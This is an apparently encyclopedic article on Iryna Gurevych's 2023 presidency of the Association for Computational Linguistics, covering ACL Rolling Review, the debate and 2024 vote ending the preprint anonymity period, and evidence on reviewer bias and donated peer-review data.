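# Iryna Gurevych as President of the Association for Computational Linguistics: Peer Review, Anonymity and AI Writing Tools

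## The ACL presidency and Gurevych's year in office

Iryna Gurevych is a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, where she heads the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing (UKP) Lab. She studied linguistics in Vinnytsia, Ukraine, and earned a doctorate in computational linguistics in Germany. With Nils Reimers, she developed Sentence-BERT, a method for turning sentences into lists of numbers that a computer can compare quickly. In 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, she was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for research on language and computing.

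In its yearly newsletter, ACL (2024) expected to end 2024 with more than 10,400 members. The society publishes two journals, but researchers in natural language processing (NLP) most want their papers to appear at its conferences. The annual meeting shares the society's name, so "ACL 2023" is a conference. Its sister meetings include EACL in Europe, NAACL in the Americas and EMNLP, which a special interest group called SIGDAT oversees. ACL 2023 received 4,864 submissions, according to *ACL 2023 Paper Picks* (2023), a post on Megagon Labs' company research blog. The acceptance rate was 20.73%, according to *ACL 2023 notes* (2023), written by an attendee from ÚFAL, a linguistics institute in Prague. Acceptances at these meetings count in hiring and tenure decisions, so a change in who reviews a paper, or in what the reviewer knows about its authors, can matter a good deal to a career.

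### Double-blind review, preprints and ACL Rolling Review

ACL conferences use double-blind review, in which authors take their names off the manuscript and reviewers do not sign their reports. The hope is that a student at an obscure university gets the same reading as a famous laboratory. Many authors also post a preprint, a version of the paper that goes online before or without peer review, often on the open server arXiv and under their own names. A reviewer who has seen a preprint that names its authors knows who wrote the paper.

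Traditionally, each conference ran its own reviewing, and a paper rejected by one went to new reviewers at the next, who started over. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), proposed in 2020, splits the process in two. Authors first submit to ARR in one of its regular cycles. Reviewers write reports, the authors may correct factual errors, and an action editor (the counterpart of a conference's area chair) writes a meta-review that weighs the reports and scores the paper.

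ARR's part ends there. The authors can then "commit" the paper, with its reviews, to a conference, revise it for another round, or take it to a venue outside the system. The program chairs, the researchers who run paper selection for one conference, accept or reject the paper only after the authors commit it. ACL Rolling Review's *Response to ACL 2023 Questions* (2023), a long set of answers to members, explains that reviewing is kept separate from acceptance decisions so that program chairs are free to build their own programme.

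### What a president can do

ACL members elect a vice-president-elect, who becomes vice-president, president and then past president, changing office each January. Under ACL's *Updated Constitution*, each office lasts one year, and the Executive Committee, the society's board, has to confirm the succession. The society's secretary, Shiqi Zhao, announced in *ACL 2020 Election Results* (2020) that Gurevych had won the vote, and her university published the news on 5 November. Gurevych was vice-president-elect in 2021, vice-president in 2022, president in 2023 and past president in 2024, after which she left the board. Past presidents also serve three years on the committee that nominates candidates for the society's elections, and chair it in the last year, which for Gurevych is 2026.

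Each officer in line for the presidency looks after one future conference, and Gurevych's was ACL 2024. Under ACL's *Officer Duties*, an old guide that uses the 2001 meeting as its example, the vice-president oversees the choice of site for the conference that follows his or her presidency, and the president then gets its organising committee started. Much of this was under way before Gurevych became president. ACL's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022) record that four draft bids had come in from the Asia-Pacific region by late January 2022, and that by mid-March ACL 2024 had a general chair in France and program chairs in Taiwan, Europe and the United States.

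The president's powers over policy are mostly procedural. She and the secretary draw up the agenda for the Executive Committee's meetings. She chairs those meetings and the members' business meeting at the annual conference. Between meetings she follows the board's discussions and asks the secretary to call a vote when some consensus seems to have formed. She also gives the after-dinner speech at the conference banquet.

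The committee makes decisions by vote, and the president has no veto under the constitution. In an ordinary year the committee has thirteen members: five officers, the past president, the editor of the society's journal, the chairs of three regional chapters and three members at large. They decide when and where conferences are held, appoint the organisers, set up committees and fix the fees. Only the treasurer can sign contracts for the society, and changing the constitution requires a ballot of the whole membership.

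A smaller matter from the same year shows how the ACL makes rules. In July 2023 the board asked Chengqing Zong, who was two places behind Gurevych in the line of succession to the presidency, to form a working group on authorship. The group debated a draft for several months, the Executive Committee voted on it, and the result became the society's policy on changing a paper's list of authors. Zong's account is in ACL's *2024Q1 Reports* (2024). A president who wants to change a rule has to follow the same process, although she sets the agenda.

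### Her aims and the record of 2023

Gurevych's programme had diversity as its theme, according to her university's announcement of her election, TU Darmstadt's *Prof. Dr. Iryna Gurevych elected as future president (2023) of the Association* (2020). She meant to bring together knowledge from AI, linguistics and their subfields. She wanted the society to encourage more kinds of contribution, including theory, new datasets, language resources and newly defined problems alongside technical work. She also wanted to find and support members from underrepresented countries, and to develop conferences that people could attend on site or online. The programme, published two years before ChatGPT's release, included nothing about anonymity or machine-written text.

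The fullest evidence of what she did in office comes from a four-hour board meeting in Toronto on 9 July 2023, the day before the main conference opened. ACL's *2023Q3 Agenda* (2023) lists her beside four of the nine items. She left with two tasks, according to ACL's *2023Q3 Minutes* (2023). She shared the first with the linguist Emily Bender, who was next in line for the presidency. They were to write a rule that at least one author of every accepted paper must register by the early deadline, and to work out with SIGDAT's officers how EMNLP 2023 could apply it. Her second task was to form a working group to review the anonymity period, the society's ban on posting or publicising a preprint under the authors' names around the time of review. Her other two items, on authorship and on how to commemorate members who had died, went to Zong and Zhao.

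Several other items that morning fit her election programme. The board discussed a three-year plan to balance conference locations globally, and cheaper or sliding-scale registration for people attending online. It also heard that ACL 2023 was letting remote authors present on screens at the venue, though there were only eight screens. But her name is not on the tasks that came out of the location and hybrid-conference discussions, and other members had raised the hybrid item. The discussions show that the board was working on issues she had said she cared about, but they are not strong evidence that she drove the work.

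In her short written report to the same meeting, one of ACL's *2023Q3 Reports* (2023), Gurevych wrote that ACL 2024 would meet in Bangkok from 11 to 16 August, with the final decision on the venue still pending. She also reported that discussions with ARR had continued, that the society had approved a budget for ARR's technical development, and that both ACL 2024 and NAACL 2024 would take papers only through ARR. In ÚFAL's notes, the attendee from Prague recorded only one point from her presidential address: "ACL 2024 will be ARR only".

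### The panel on large language models

The report also announced a panel she was organising on the future of NLP in the era of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. She chaired the panel, which filled the last hour of the business meeting on 11 July. The programme, in ACL (2023), lists Dan Klein of the University of California, Berkeley, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face and Roy Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The society's archive holds the video under Klein, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), *Panel*, where the speakers include a fourth guest, Diyi Yang of Stanford.

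Each speaker was to make a statement of five to seven minutes before a discussion with the audience. The brief covered artificial general intelligence, "responsible NLP", hallucinations, bias, the future job market, the contest between open science and commercial models, and technical problems such as multimodality (models that handle images or sound as well as text).

The Prague notes outline Klein's part. He argued that NLP no longer solves the problems of computational linguistics, that scientific processes were giving way to commercial ones, and that NLP systems had gone "from too bad to too good". The last change was awkward for a research society because many of its members had built careers on making weak systems somewhat better.

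Megagon Labs' *ACL 2023 Conference Highlights* summarizes Gurevych's panel together with two others at the conference, so it does not show who argued what. Panelists complained that companies announced their models' capabilities without any agreed standard of evaluation, and some thought universities could take the lead on evaluation. They worried that academics lacked the resources to contribute much else. They thought open models were more transparent and accountable than closed ones, but also easier to use for spreading misinformation. They also noted that these systems were too expensive for much of the global south, a concern close to Gurevych's election aim of supporting underrepresented countries.

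A day before the panel, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in his keynote that large language models understand what they are saying. Bender was first to the microphone to ask what he meant by "understand" and how anyone could test it, and the queue behind her grew to fill a third of the aisle. The panel settled no policy, and the conference's program chairs, not Gurevych, set its rules on AI writing tools.

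### The move to ARR as the only route

The ARR announcement did affect every author, because it meant that direct submission to EACL, NAACL and ACL 2024 would end. Gurevych reported the decision and sat on the board that paid for ARR's software, but she did not make it. The program and general chairs of the three conferences agreed on it together, with feedback from ARR, ARR's board and the Executive Committee, as ACL explained to members who had missed the business meeting.

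The first argument for the change is that it avoids wasting reviews. When a conference rejects a paper reviewed through ARR, the paper keeps its reviews, and its authors can offer it to another conference without a new round. If they revise it first, ARR tries to return it to the same reviewers, who need less time because they already know the paper. A single system can also track over the years who reviews well, which separate conferences cannot easily do. ARR had also been delivering its reviews on time since it moved to two-month cycles.

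Many members were still unhappy, and the most pointed complaint in the questions to ACL Rolling Review (ARR) was that authors wait two months and get no decision. One member called this "the day one design flaw". A journal or conference accepts or rejects a paper, whereas under ARR even excellent scores do not guarantee acceptance.

ARR replied that the delay depends on when conferences set their commitment deadlines, and that the chairs had set them well for 2024. A paper submitted for ACL 2024 on 15 February would have its reviews by 15 April. Its authors could commit it by 20 April and hear the result on 15 May. The process would take three months, compared with the three and a half that ARR estimated for an ordinary conference. Authors could also change their minds after reading their reviews, and for this reason ARR called its system "strictly better" than the old one.

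The reply is convincing on speed, at least for papers that enter a cycle shortly before a conference, but it does less to address the complaint that authors could not tell whether their papers would be accepted. According to ARR, papers with a meta-review score of 5 were almost always accepted, those with a 4 usually were, and those with a 3 sometimes were. Rejected authors wanted to know why. ARR answered that program chairs could write justifications but that this would take significant extra effort, and that ordinary conferences also reject papers with good scores. A senior area chair who helped make these decisions for NAACL 2022 had also found the job "extremely difficult" because reviewers had not recommended papers for any particular venue.

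ARR's founders had hoped to spread reviewing across the year by letting authors submit whenever a paper was ready. Tying cycles to conference deadlines, the remedy for delay, works against that aim because submissions surge around the deadlines again. ARR conceded that cycles without a deadline had been smaller, and it expected habits to change slowly.

It was also unclear whether the community had consented to making ARR the only submission route. One member read the submission statistics for ACL 2023 as a clear preference for submitting directly to the conference. ARR disagreed, saying it had deliberately arranged for the direct deadline to fall later so that authors would choose that route and ARR's cycles would stay small while it improved the system. That explanation makes the statistics a poor measure of opinion. ARR had better evidence in a 2022 survey, in which the community broadly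 supported rolling review while listing many faults. But people could support ARR as one route without wanting it to be the only one. Members who asked for a referendum were promised another survey in 2024, when the change would already be in force.

Separating reviewing from acceptance decisions also made the acceptance rate ambiguous, though one questioner wanted it for "hiring and tenure decisions based on elite publication metrics". ACL 2022 accepted 701 papers for its main conference. That was 20.75% of the 3,378 papers whose authors had named it as their preferred venue or committed to it, but 36.54% of the 1,918 that authors committed after seeing their reviews. For 2024 the organisers chose to record each author's intended conference at submission, which keeps the rate closer to the older, lower figure.

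ACL 2024 used the new system, and Gurevych, by then past president, was still the board member responsible for it. The society had tried many changes to peer review but seldom studied the results, and in early 2024 the board was considering a proposal for a standing committee to do so. Board members worried about how it would fit with a new committee on publication ethics and how long people should serve. ACL's *2024Q1 Minutes (public version)* (2024) record that Gurevych was assigned to revise the proposal. By August the committee existed, with nine members and a mandate to analyse the society's internal review data and publish its findings. ACL listed Schwartz, from Gurevych's panel, as one of the co-chairs, but Gurevych herself was not a member.

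ARR now runs five cycles a year. In 2023 a member asked whether it could force authors to write at least six reviews for each publication, and ARR answered that it had no plans for such rules. It has since moved some way towards them, with awards for good reviewers and sanctions for negligent ones from 2025, and reviewing duties for authors in 2026.

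## Whether to end the ban on publicising papers under review

In July 2023 the board asked Gurevych to have the rule reviewed, which she had helped to write. In August 2017 the Executive Committee had appointed twelve people to work out how ACL conferences should treat preprints. Joakim Nivre, a member of the board, chaired the group, and Gurevych joined it as a program co-chair of ACL 2018, according to ACL's list of board resolutions. The board accepted the group's proposal that October. The rule took effect with NAACL 2018 and with the 1 January 2018 deadline at the journal *Transactions of the ACL* (TACL). TACL (2017) told authors that the first anonymity period would begin on 1 December.

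### What authors could and could not post

Under ACL's policy, the ban ran "from 1 month before the submission deadline until the time of notification", or until the authors withdrew the paper. During that time they could not post the paper online under their names or update a copy that was already there. Conferences were to reject any submission that broke the rule. Authors could not avoid the ban by changing the title or posting only an abstract, because under ACL's guidelines for authors, any text with essentially the same scientific content counted as a version of the paper.

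Authors could post an anonymous preprint at any time, though few platforms accepted one. They could also post under their own names before the anonymity period began, although ACL encouraged them to wait. If they did post, they had to tell the program chairs and leave any reference to the preprint out of the submission. ACL also asked them not to advertise it during the period. The ban on updates was meant to stop "flag planting", or posting a placeholder early to claim an idea and filling in the work later. In 2021 the board made one exception to the ban, for corrections to people's names.

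Suppose a paper is due on 15 February, so the anonymity period begins on 15 January. If the authors put it on arXiv under their names on 10 January, they break no rule. They must declare the preprint and leave it unchanged until the decision, but it stays online, and a reviewer who searches for the topic in March may well find it with the names attached. If they post it on 20 January instead, the conference rejects the submission.

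ACL Rolling Review (ARR) made the wait longer, because the ban applied once for the review cycle and again for the commitment to a conference. Under the ACL 2024 timetable, the second period would have begun on 20 March, a month before the commitment deadline, while the first was still running. Authors who had not posted their papers by 14 January would have had to wait four months. With a longer gap between review and commitment, the ban could also stop and restart. ARR gave the example of a paper submitted in October 2023 and committed to NAACL the next February. Its authors could post it between 15 December and 15 January, but not in the weeks on either side. Several of the questions members sent in at ACL 2023 were requests for an explanation of these rules.

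### The survey behind the rule

The 2017 group had a survey of the membership to work from. *Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing* (Foster, Hearst and colleagues, 2017) lists 623 complete responses from that June, from about a fifth of the society's members. Of the respondents, 88% considered double-blind review important. Asked to weigh it against the freedom to post preprints, 65% put double-blind review first and 9% put preprints first.

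Many respondents wanted a stricter rule than the one they got. In a question that allowed several answers, 240 people chose a ban on preprints before acceptance, and 147 of them, 24% of the whole sample, chose nothing else. A full ban would probably not have stopped most submissions, since 87% expected to keep submitting under one. The board nevertheless chose a compromise meant to protect review "without sacrificing the positive effects of preprint publishing". ACL's *New Policies for Submission, Review and Citation* credited both the survey and a discussion at that summer's business meeting in Vancouver.

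At the time, only 22% of respondents posted preprints of their papers always or often, and 28% of those who used preprint servers usually posted before the conference had decided. Just over half (55%) wanted ACL to lobby the servers to accept anonymous uploads, with names added after acceptance. This would have let authors publish early without telling reviewers who they were, but arXiv did not agree. ARR eventually offered its own anonymous preprints, which authors could choose when they submitted.

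### The case for keeping the ban

Defenders of the ban cite evidence that reviewers judge a paper more favourably when they know it comes from a famous author or institution. Double-blind review cannot remove that advantage once a signed preprint, perhaps promoted in a popular social media thread, has revealed the authors' names.

The ban did not keep every paper offline during review, but it could still be worth having, because each paper that did stay offline was one more that reviewers had to judge by its contents. As one respondent told Foster and colleagues, "Double-blind reviewing does not need to be perfect and pure to be useful". At ACL 2023, authors reported preprints for 13.8% of direct submissions. The program chairs concluded that the embargo was working, in the sense that this number was "not very high" (ACL, 2023).

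There is also a case for making the rule binding on everyone, because choosing to stay anonymous protects an author less if well-known groups all post under their names. A missing name then suggests an unknown one. If posting early brings attention, authors who would rather spend another month checking their results are under pressure to post too. Another respondent in 2017 complained that a community that encourages early posting penalises people "who value quality more than short-term hypes".

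Defenders could answer part of the worry about being scooped by pointing to ACL's citation policy, which treats any paper that appears less than three months before the deadline as contemporaneous, so authors do not have to run new experiments to compare their work with it. That protects them from an unreasonable reviewer but does not help much with readers, who may remember whichever paper they saw first.

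### The case for ending it

Critics of the ban thought that it delayed useful work and did little to hide names. A group that finished a month early could post its paper without breaking the rules, and reviewers could then find it. An anonymous respondent to a 2022 survey on ACL reviewing wrote in *Comment 267* that people were "racing to finish their papers a month before the submission deadline" so that they could post without disqualifying themselves. The respondent argued that the rule effectively made the deadline a month earlier for many authors.

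A large laboratory with plenty of computers and co-authors is better placed to win that race than a student working alone. Researchers who lost it had to wait, while those who submitted to machine-learning conferences could post at any time. According to *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026), critics argued that the ban hurt early-career researchers, who need people to see their work and who suffer most if a similar paper appears while theirs is under embargo. Four months of silence usually does a senior professor little harm, but it may hurt a doctoral student who is applying for jobs that spring. One graduate student interviewed for the paper, from a less prolific institution, said that the rule reinforced the "academic isolation" of researchers with few resources.

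The most careful argument for relaxing the rule came from Yoav Goldberg, a member of the 2023 working group, who posted it in a personal capacity as yoavg that September. Goldberg distinguishes bias against an author from bias in an author's favour. Authors who fear bias against them can stay off arXiv, and the experience of machine-learning conferences suggests that enough people do this that anonymity doesn't look suspicious. Bias in an author's favour is unfair, but Goldberg asks more narrowly whose paper loses its place when a famous author's paper gets a higher score than it deserves.

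Goldberg's answer depends on how conferences select papers. Chairs sort the submissions in each subject track roughly into accept, borderline and reject, then take the first group and fill the remaining places from the second. A higher score for a rival doesn't hurt papers that would be rejected anyway, or clear accepts other than the lowest-ranked one, and it hardly affects papers in other tracks. The harm therefore falls mainly on borderline papers in the same track as a borderline paper by someone famous. He adds that in the fast-moving tracks where this is most likely, authors already have a strong reason to post early, because somebody else may publish first at a conference with no embargo.

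The argument shows clearly who is exposed, but it covers only one rival at a time, and the effects of several rivals add up. If a track has 20 places and 15 go to clear accepts, 20 borderline papers competing for the other five each have a 25% chance. If reviewers' regard for well-known names lifts three of those papers into the accept pile, two places are left for the other 17, and their chance drops to about 12%. A small change in score also matters most for borderline papers.

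Goldberg also suggested that a famous author's success with a neglected topic could help others by making the topic respectable. A commenter, lianghuang3, "completely" disagreed, arguing that the lesser-known author would have been scooped and would find it harder to publish. Goldberg agreed that being scooped was no advantage, but still expected later papers on the topic to have an easier time.

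### From the July minute to the January vote

In Toronto, the board called for a group "that includes people taking different positions" to review the old policy and survey the community broadly. ACL's minutes name Gurevych for this task and two related ones, encouraging people to use and cite anonymous preprints and working out a protocol for citing them. So in July the board was still interested in a solution that would keep authors' names hidden.

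By September ACL was asking the community whether to drop the embargo altogether. Its *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* (2023) sought responses by 22 September to two proposed changes. The first would let authors put their submitted papers online at any time, and the second would let them mention those preprints at any time, including on social media. According to the call, the two changes together amounted to cancelling the anonymity period. The call listed twelve contacts, with Gurevych first, and was signed "ACL Working Group", with no chair named. At least three of the twelve, Gurevych, Nivre and Jason Eisner, had also belonged to the group that wrote the original rule.

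The group's formation had already caused some friction. In 2017 the board had voted on a list of twelve names, but in 2023 it left Gurevych to form the group. Luciana Benotti, who sat on the board as chair of the North American chapter, complained to the chapter's board on 8 September that ACL's Executive Committee had not selected the members. She also said the group had nobody from the Global South or from EquiCL, ACL's interest group on equity and diversity.

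At that meeting, recorded in NAACL (2023), members discussed whether NAACL 2024 should drop the anonymity period without waiting for ACL. Diyi Yang, a contact for the survey, described a trade-off between sharing work sooner and risking biased reviews. When someone proposed talking to arXiv about anonymous preprints, she replied that arXiv had turned down some earlier proposals. Benotti argued that dropping the rule would make double-blind review impossible and benefit prestigious authors and institutions. She wanted the survey to record respondents' affiliations, and Yang promised to suggest it. Another member warned that separate rules for NAACL would be "a logistics nightmare". Yang and a colleague favoured waiting for the survey, which would also be open to researchers who had not paid for ACL membership.

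After several months, the working group delivered a report with recommendations. The Executive Committee approved it on 12 January 2024, and ACL (2024) applied the new policy to all later deadlines. Gurevych had become past president less than two weeks earlier and still had a seat on the board, but ACL's list of resolutions shows only that the vote passed and doesn't show how anyone voted. The anonymity period for the 15 February deadline would have started on 15 January. Instead, ACL 2024 became the first annual meeting since 2017 to take submissions without one.

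Papers already under review followed a transitional rule. According to NAACL's *Anonymity policy changes* (2024), authors in ARR's December cycle could not post their papers until the cycle ended on 15 February. Authors whose reviews came from the October cycle or earlier could post at once if they had not resubmitted in December.

### What replaced the ban

Submissions are still anonymous, but authors may now post and discuss the same work elsewhere under their names at any time. ACL warned them not to "overpublicize" it. Before accepting a paper, the society wants qualified reviewers to vouch for it without knowing who wrote it, and fewer can do so if the paper has been widely advertised.

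The new system therefore relies on finding out whether reviewers know who wrote a paper. Under the old rule, reviewers who discovered an author's identity were supposed to tell the area chair. Now the review form asks every reviewer about it. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) instructs reviewers to read the paper and form a first impression before searching for related work, to avoid looking for the paper itself, and to disclose whether they know or can guess who the authors are. In some cases they should ask for a different paper. When ARR announced the change, it said it would give priority to reviews by people who did not know who the authors were.

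This improves on the embargo because it also covers a paper posted five weeks before the deadline, which the old rule allowed. But it depends on having enough reviewers and on their being candid. On a popular topic, the people best able to judge a paper are likely to have seen it already, so an editor may have to choose between an expert who knows who wrote it and a less expert reviewer who does not.

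The board also created extra awards for authors who do not publicise their papers during review, and approved their implementation on 14 March 2024. ACL's awards policy describes them as a way to reduce the "publicity deficit" of work that stayed anonymous throughout. The committee first chooses the best and outstanding papers from everything accepted. It then makes a second selection from the unpublicised papers that have not yet won, naming up to 0.25% of them best papers and 1.5 to 2.5% outstanding papers. If there were 1,200 such papers, that would mean up to three more best papers and between 18 and 30 more outstanding ones. These winners receive the same titles as the others, so their awards do not look second-class. Organisers have to check eligibility after they make the final acceptance decisions but before they notify authors, according to *Best Paper Award Chair*, ACL's guide for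 the people who run the awards.

The awards benefit the few who win them. Most authors have only a small chance of winning, which they have to weigh against the more certain benefit of having people read their work several months earlier.

### The Ethics Committee's objections

ACL's Ethics Committee complained in its early 2024 report to the board, which ACL published, that the survey had gone ahead "without consulting our committee". The committee had written directly to the working group to avoid disrupting work already under way, and it included the letter in its report.

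In its letter, the committee praised the group's efforts to reach people through several emails and social media. But it worried that the people who answered might differ from those who did not, and that some of those with most to lose were not on social media. It recommended focus groups with under-represented researchers, who might raise problems that a questionnaire's designers had not thought of. A survey could then measure how common those problems were. The committee also wanted members from the Global South, EquiCL and poorly represented ACL chapters to take part, and it asked the group not to rely on social media to discuss the results.

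The committee argued that any preprint platform the community used should protect double-blind review and require anonymous submission. This would have ruled out ordinary use of arXiv during review. Having failed to persuade arXiv to change, ACL would have had to move authors to another platform, where they would have lost many of the readers who made posting worthwhile.

The criticism of the method is stronger. People with firm opinions about preprints are more likely to answer a survey about them, and opening it to non-members adds respondents without making the sample representative. The 2017 survey had a similar problem. Foster and colleagues noticed that researchers from well-known institutions seemed to be over-represented, though respondents may have overrated their employers. Neither survey can be treated as a vote of the whole community. Focus groups, though, would have been of much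 use only before the survey, which was already out when the committee wrote.

The committee was not unanimous. It told the board that its recommendations had been acknowledged, but reported no fuller reply. It also said that some of its members were unhappy with the outcome. The safeguards the board adopted address the committee's concern about what reviewers know, but not its request for focus groups.

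### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree partly about how much a well-known name helps a paper in review. The Ethics Committee took it as established that well-known names and institutions sway reviewers. Goldberg doubted that the effect was large in NLP, since authors famous enough to benefit are also practised at writing papers that get accepted. If a well-known group's papers score higher, some of the difference may reflect better papers, and a comparison that ignores this will exaggerate the bias.

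Even a large bias would justify the embargo only if the embargo kept names from reviewers who would otherwise have learned them. The 13.8% figure from ACL 2023 is encouraging, but it does not show how many authors would have posted without the rule. It also does not settle the complaint about early finishers, because the authors who managed to post before the period opened may have been those whose names influence reviewers most.

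It is also unclear whom the rule disadvantaged. In 2017 graduate students were the most likely to post preprints, with 56% doing so at least sometimes, compared with 36% of academic researchers. That supports the claim that an embargo was hard on junior researchers. But 51% of men and only 34% of women posted at least sometimes, so the freedom to post did not appeal equally to everyone double-blind review was supposed to protect.

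## What the evidence shows about preprints and reviewer bias

When the board voted in January 2024, the most direct evidence on how authors' names affect computer-science reviews came from outside NLP. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) reported an experiment at a web search and data mining conference that had always shown reviewers the authors' names. They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups. One group saw names and affiliations, both when choosing papers and when writing reviews, and the other never saw them. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

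Reviewers who could see the names favored papers from well-known sources. Having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive score by 1.63, a link to a top university by 1.58, and a link to Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a paper with a 25% chance of a positive score would rise to about 35% with a famous author and 41% with a link to one of those companies.

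These figures may be somewhat too high. Tomkins and colleagues used the scores of reviewers who saw no names to measure each paper's quality, then looked for any further effect of fame. But two such reviewers of the same paper agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.38. If papers from top companies really are a little better, this noisy measure would miss part of the difference, and the analysis would count that part as bias. Reviewers who saw names also slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies when choosing which papers to bid for. On the other hand, even these reviewers read manuscripts without names on them, which probably weakened the effect of fame.

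The evidence is less clear on who loses when reviewers see names. In an older experiment at the *American Economic Review*, summarised by Tomkins and colleagues, authors from middle-ranking institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were, while those from the top and bottom saw no significant difference. Information Matters' *Does Double Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias* (2022) describes a study in which hiding names did not raise the ratings of the bottom third of research groups. This may be because reviewers treat an unknown name much like no name. Anonymity would then help lesser-known authors mainly by removing their famous competitors' advantage.

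All of this supports double-blind review, which ACL kept. The case for an embargo also depends on how often preprints give the names away.

### Recognised papers at ACL 2023

*Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023), which covers the last full year of the ban, found that about 91% of the 12,606 reviews came from people who did not know who had written the paper. In 4.5% the reviewer had already seen the paper, nearly always as a preprint, and in another 4.1% the reviewer had a good guess from the content about who wrote it. Authors had declared preprints for 628 submissions, and reviewers recognised 306 of them, or 49%. Reviewers also reported preprints for 102 submissions whose authors had declared none. The chairs could not tell whether those authors had broken the rules or the reviewers were remembering similar papers.

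Reviewers gave higher scores to papers they recognised. The odds of a better soundness score were 1.75 times as high when the reviewer had seen a preprint posted before the anonymity period, and 1.59 times as high when the reviewer thought they might know the authors. Excitement scores followed the same pattern. Only 73 papers were nominated for an award, and 30% of those had declared preprints, about twice the share among all submissions.

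Rogers and colleagues offered three explanations: authors may post their better papers as preprints, comments on a preprint may improve the paper, or reviewers may favour famous names. They did not settle how much each contributed, but considered the social effect "definitely present" because papers scored higher even when reviewers only guessed who wrote them. That conclusion is a little too confident, since a reviewer is most likely to guess who wrote a paper close to their own work, and may like it for that reason. Tomkins and colleagues had randomly assigned which reviewers could see authors' names, but the ACL figures did not come from such an experiment. Taken with the earlier experiment, they make some bias likely, but they can't show how much of the difference in scores it explains.

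The chairs also predicted that without the embargo, preprints would become more common and reviewers would recognise more papers. They expected reviewers to guess from a paper's content who wrote it about as often as before.

### Preprinting after the ban

Preprinting became much more common. Pranav and colleagues matched 46,923 papers from ACL venues between 2019 and 2025 with arXiv records and found that the share with an early preprint rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. Preprinting was already spreading across computer science, but the share nearly doubled in the year the ban ended, and the rule change is the obvious explanation.

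The study's count probably misses many preprints that were available during review, because it includes only those posted before the submission deadline. Authors can now post a paper the day after the deadline without breaking any rule, and every reviewer may come across it, but the study would still count it as having no preprint during review.

If reviewers still recognise about half of all preprints, the share of papers with at least one reviewer who has seen the preprint would have grown from about 7% at ACL 2023 to about 23% in 2025. This estimate is rough because the later preprinting rate comes from published papers rather than submissions, and because ARR now tries to prioritise reviewers who don't know the authors.

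Pranav and colleagues ranked institutions by how many papers each had published at these venues, to see who was posting preprints. The top 50 form the first tier, those ranked 51 to 250 the second, and all others the third. Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua and Edinburgh are in the first tier, KU Leuven and King's College London in the second, and Sussex and Syracuse in the third. The study calls the first tier "elite", but the ranking measures how much an institution publishes in NLP, so a small, distinguished group can rank below a large, ordinary one.

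By 2025, 52.2% of papers from the first tier, the institutions that already published most, had early preprints, compared with 35.8% from the third tier. Both groups had gained the same freedom to post them.

### How scores differ between institutions

The study also analysed 1,923 reviews of accepted papers, written between late 2023 and mid-2025. ARR asks reviewers whether they know who wrote the paper, so Pranav and colleagues could compare average overall scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, between reviewers who knew and those who didn't. They also compared scores for papers with and without early preprints.

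| Institution's rank | Authors unknown | Authors known | No early preprint | Early preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3.21 | 3.47 | 3.05 | 3.25 |
| 51–250 | 3.21 | 3.26 | 3.08 | 3.32 |
| 251 and below | 3.12 | 3.22 | 3.20 | 3.29 |

In the first tier, papers scored 0.26 points higher when the reviewer knew who the authors were. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores) was 0.43. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A gap of this size would appear if about half of those reviewers added half a point. The other two tiers showed no significant difference.

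The preprint results are harder to interpret. Pranav and colleagues report that first-tier institutions gained significantly more from early preprints than the others. But the raw gap was slightly larger in the second tier (0.24 points) than in the first (0.20). The second-tier gap was not statistically significant, possibly because that tier had fewer reviews. The result for known authors is better evidence that the advantage is concentrated at the top.

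According to the study's abstract, recognising authors also lowers the quality of reviews, but the results for first-tier authors do not support this. Reviewers who knew those authors wrote longer reviews (430 words on average against 368) and made vague criticisms less often (in 42% of reviews against 51%). Ratings of how helpful and actionable the reviews were barely differed, and none of these differences was significant. The study's discussion mentions a fall in helpfulness when reviewers can identify first-tier authors, but in the regression results that fall appears for papers with early preprints, whether or not the reviewer knew the authors.

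Results in the other tiers were mixed. In the second tier, reviewers who knew who the authors were gave less actionable advice. In the third, 28% of their reviews contained vague criticism, compared with 49% when reviewers didn't know, so less prominent authors may get a more careful reading when they are identified, even if they don't get a higher score. Language models graded all the reviews, using tools Gurevych had helped develop, and agreed only moderately with human judges.

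### How the reviews became public

The reviews behind this evidence came from collections that Gurevych's laboratory had begun, so she has a larger part in it than the tools do. In 2021, when she was ACL's vice-president-elect, the board gave her laboratory a mandate to collect reviews from ARR for research, according to *Donation-based Peer Review Data Collection at ARR* (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2023). Earlier researchers had mostly used reviews that machine-learning conferences put online, without clear consent from the reviewers.

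Under the new procedure, reviewers first decided whether to donate all their reviews from a given cycle. A conference then had to accept the paper, so that the reviews would not reveal unpublished ideas. Finally, the paper's authors had to agree. Reviewers stayed anonymous unless they asked for credit.

*Yes-Yes-Yes* (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2022) followed 11,621 reviews from the autumn of 2021. Reviewers donated 5,656 of them, of which 1,815 concerned accepted papers, and authors released 463, or 4% of the original number. Only 6% of the reviewers who answered the request refused, but 37% of authors explicitly refused even though their papers had been accepted. Some authors worried that unfair negative reviews would be published.

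Dycke and colleagues compared the scores at each stage. The choices of reviewers and authors hardly changed the distribution, but leaving out rejected papers shifted it upwards. The researchers did not establish what other biases donation might introduce. If well-known groups are more willing to publish their reviews, or if authors withhold embarrassing ones, a comparison between institutions could be misleading in ways the overall distribution would not show.

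The laboratory later combined donated ARR reviews with material from other venues in *NLPeer* (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2023). This openly licensed collection covers more than 5,000 papers and 11,000 reviews from five venues. Pranav and colleagues used both *NLPeer* and ARR's own collection.

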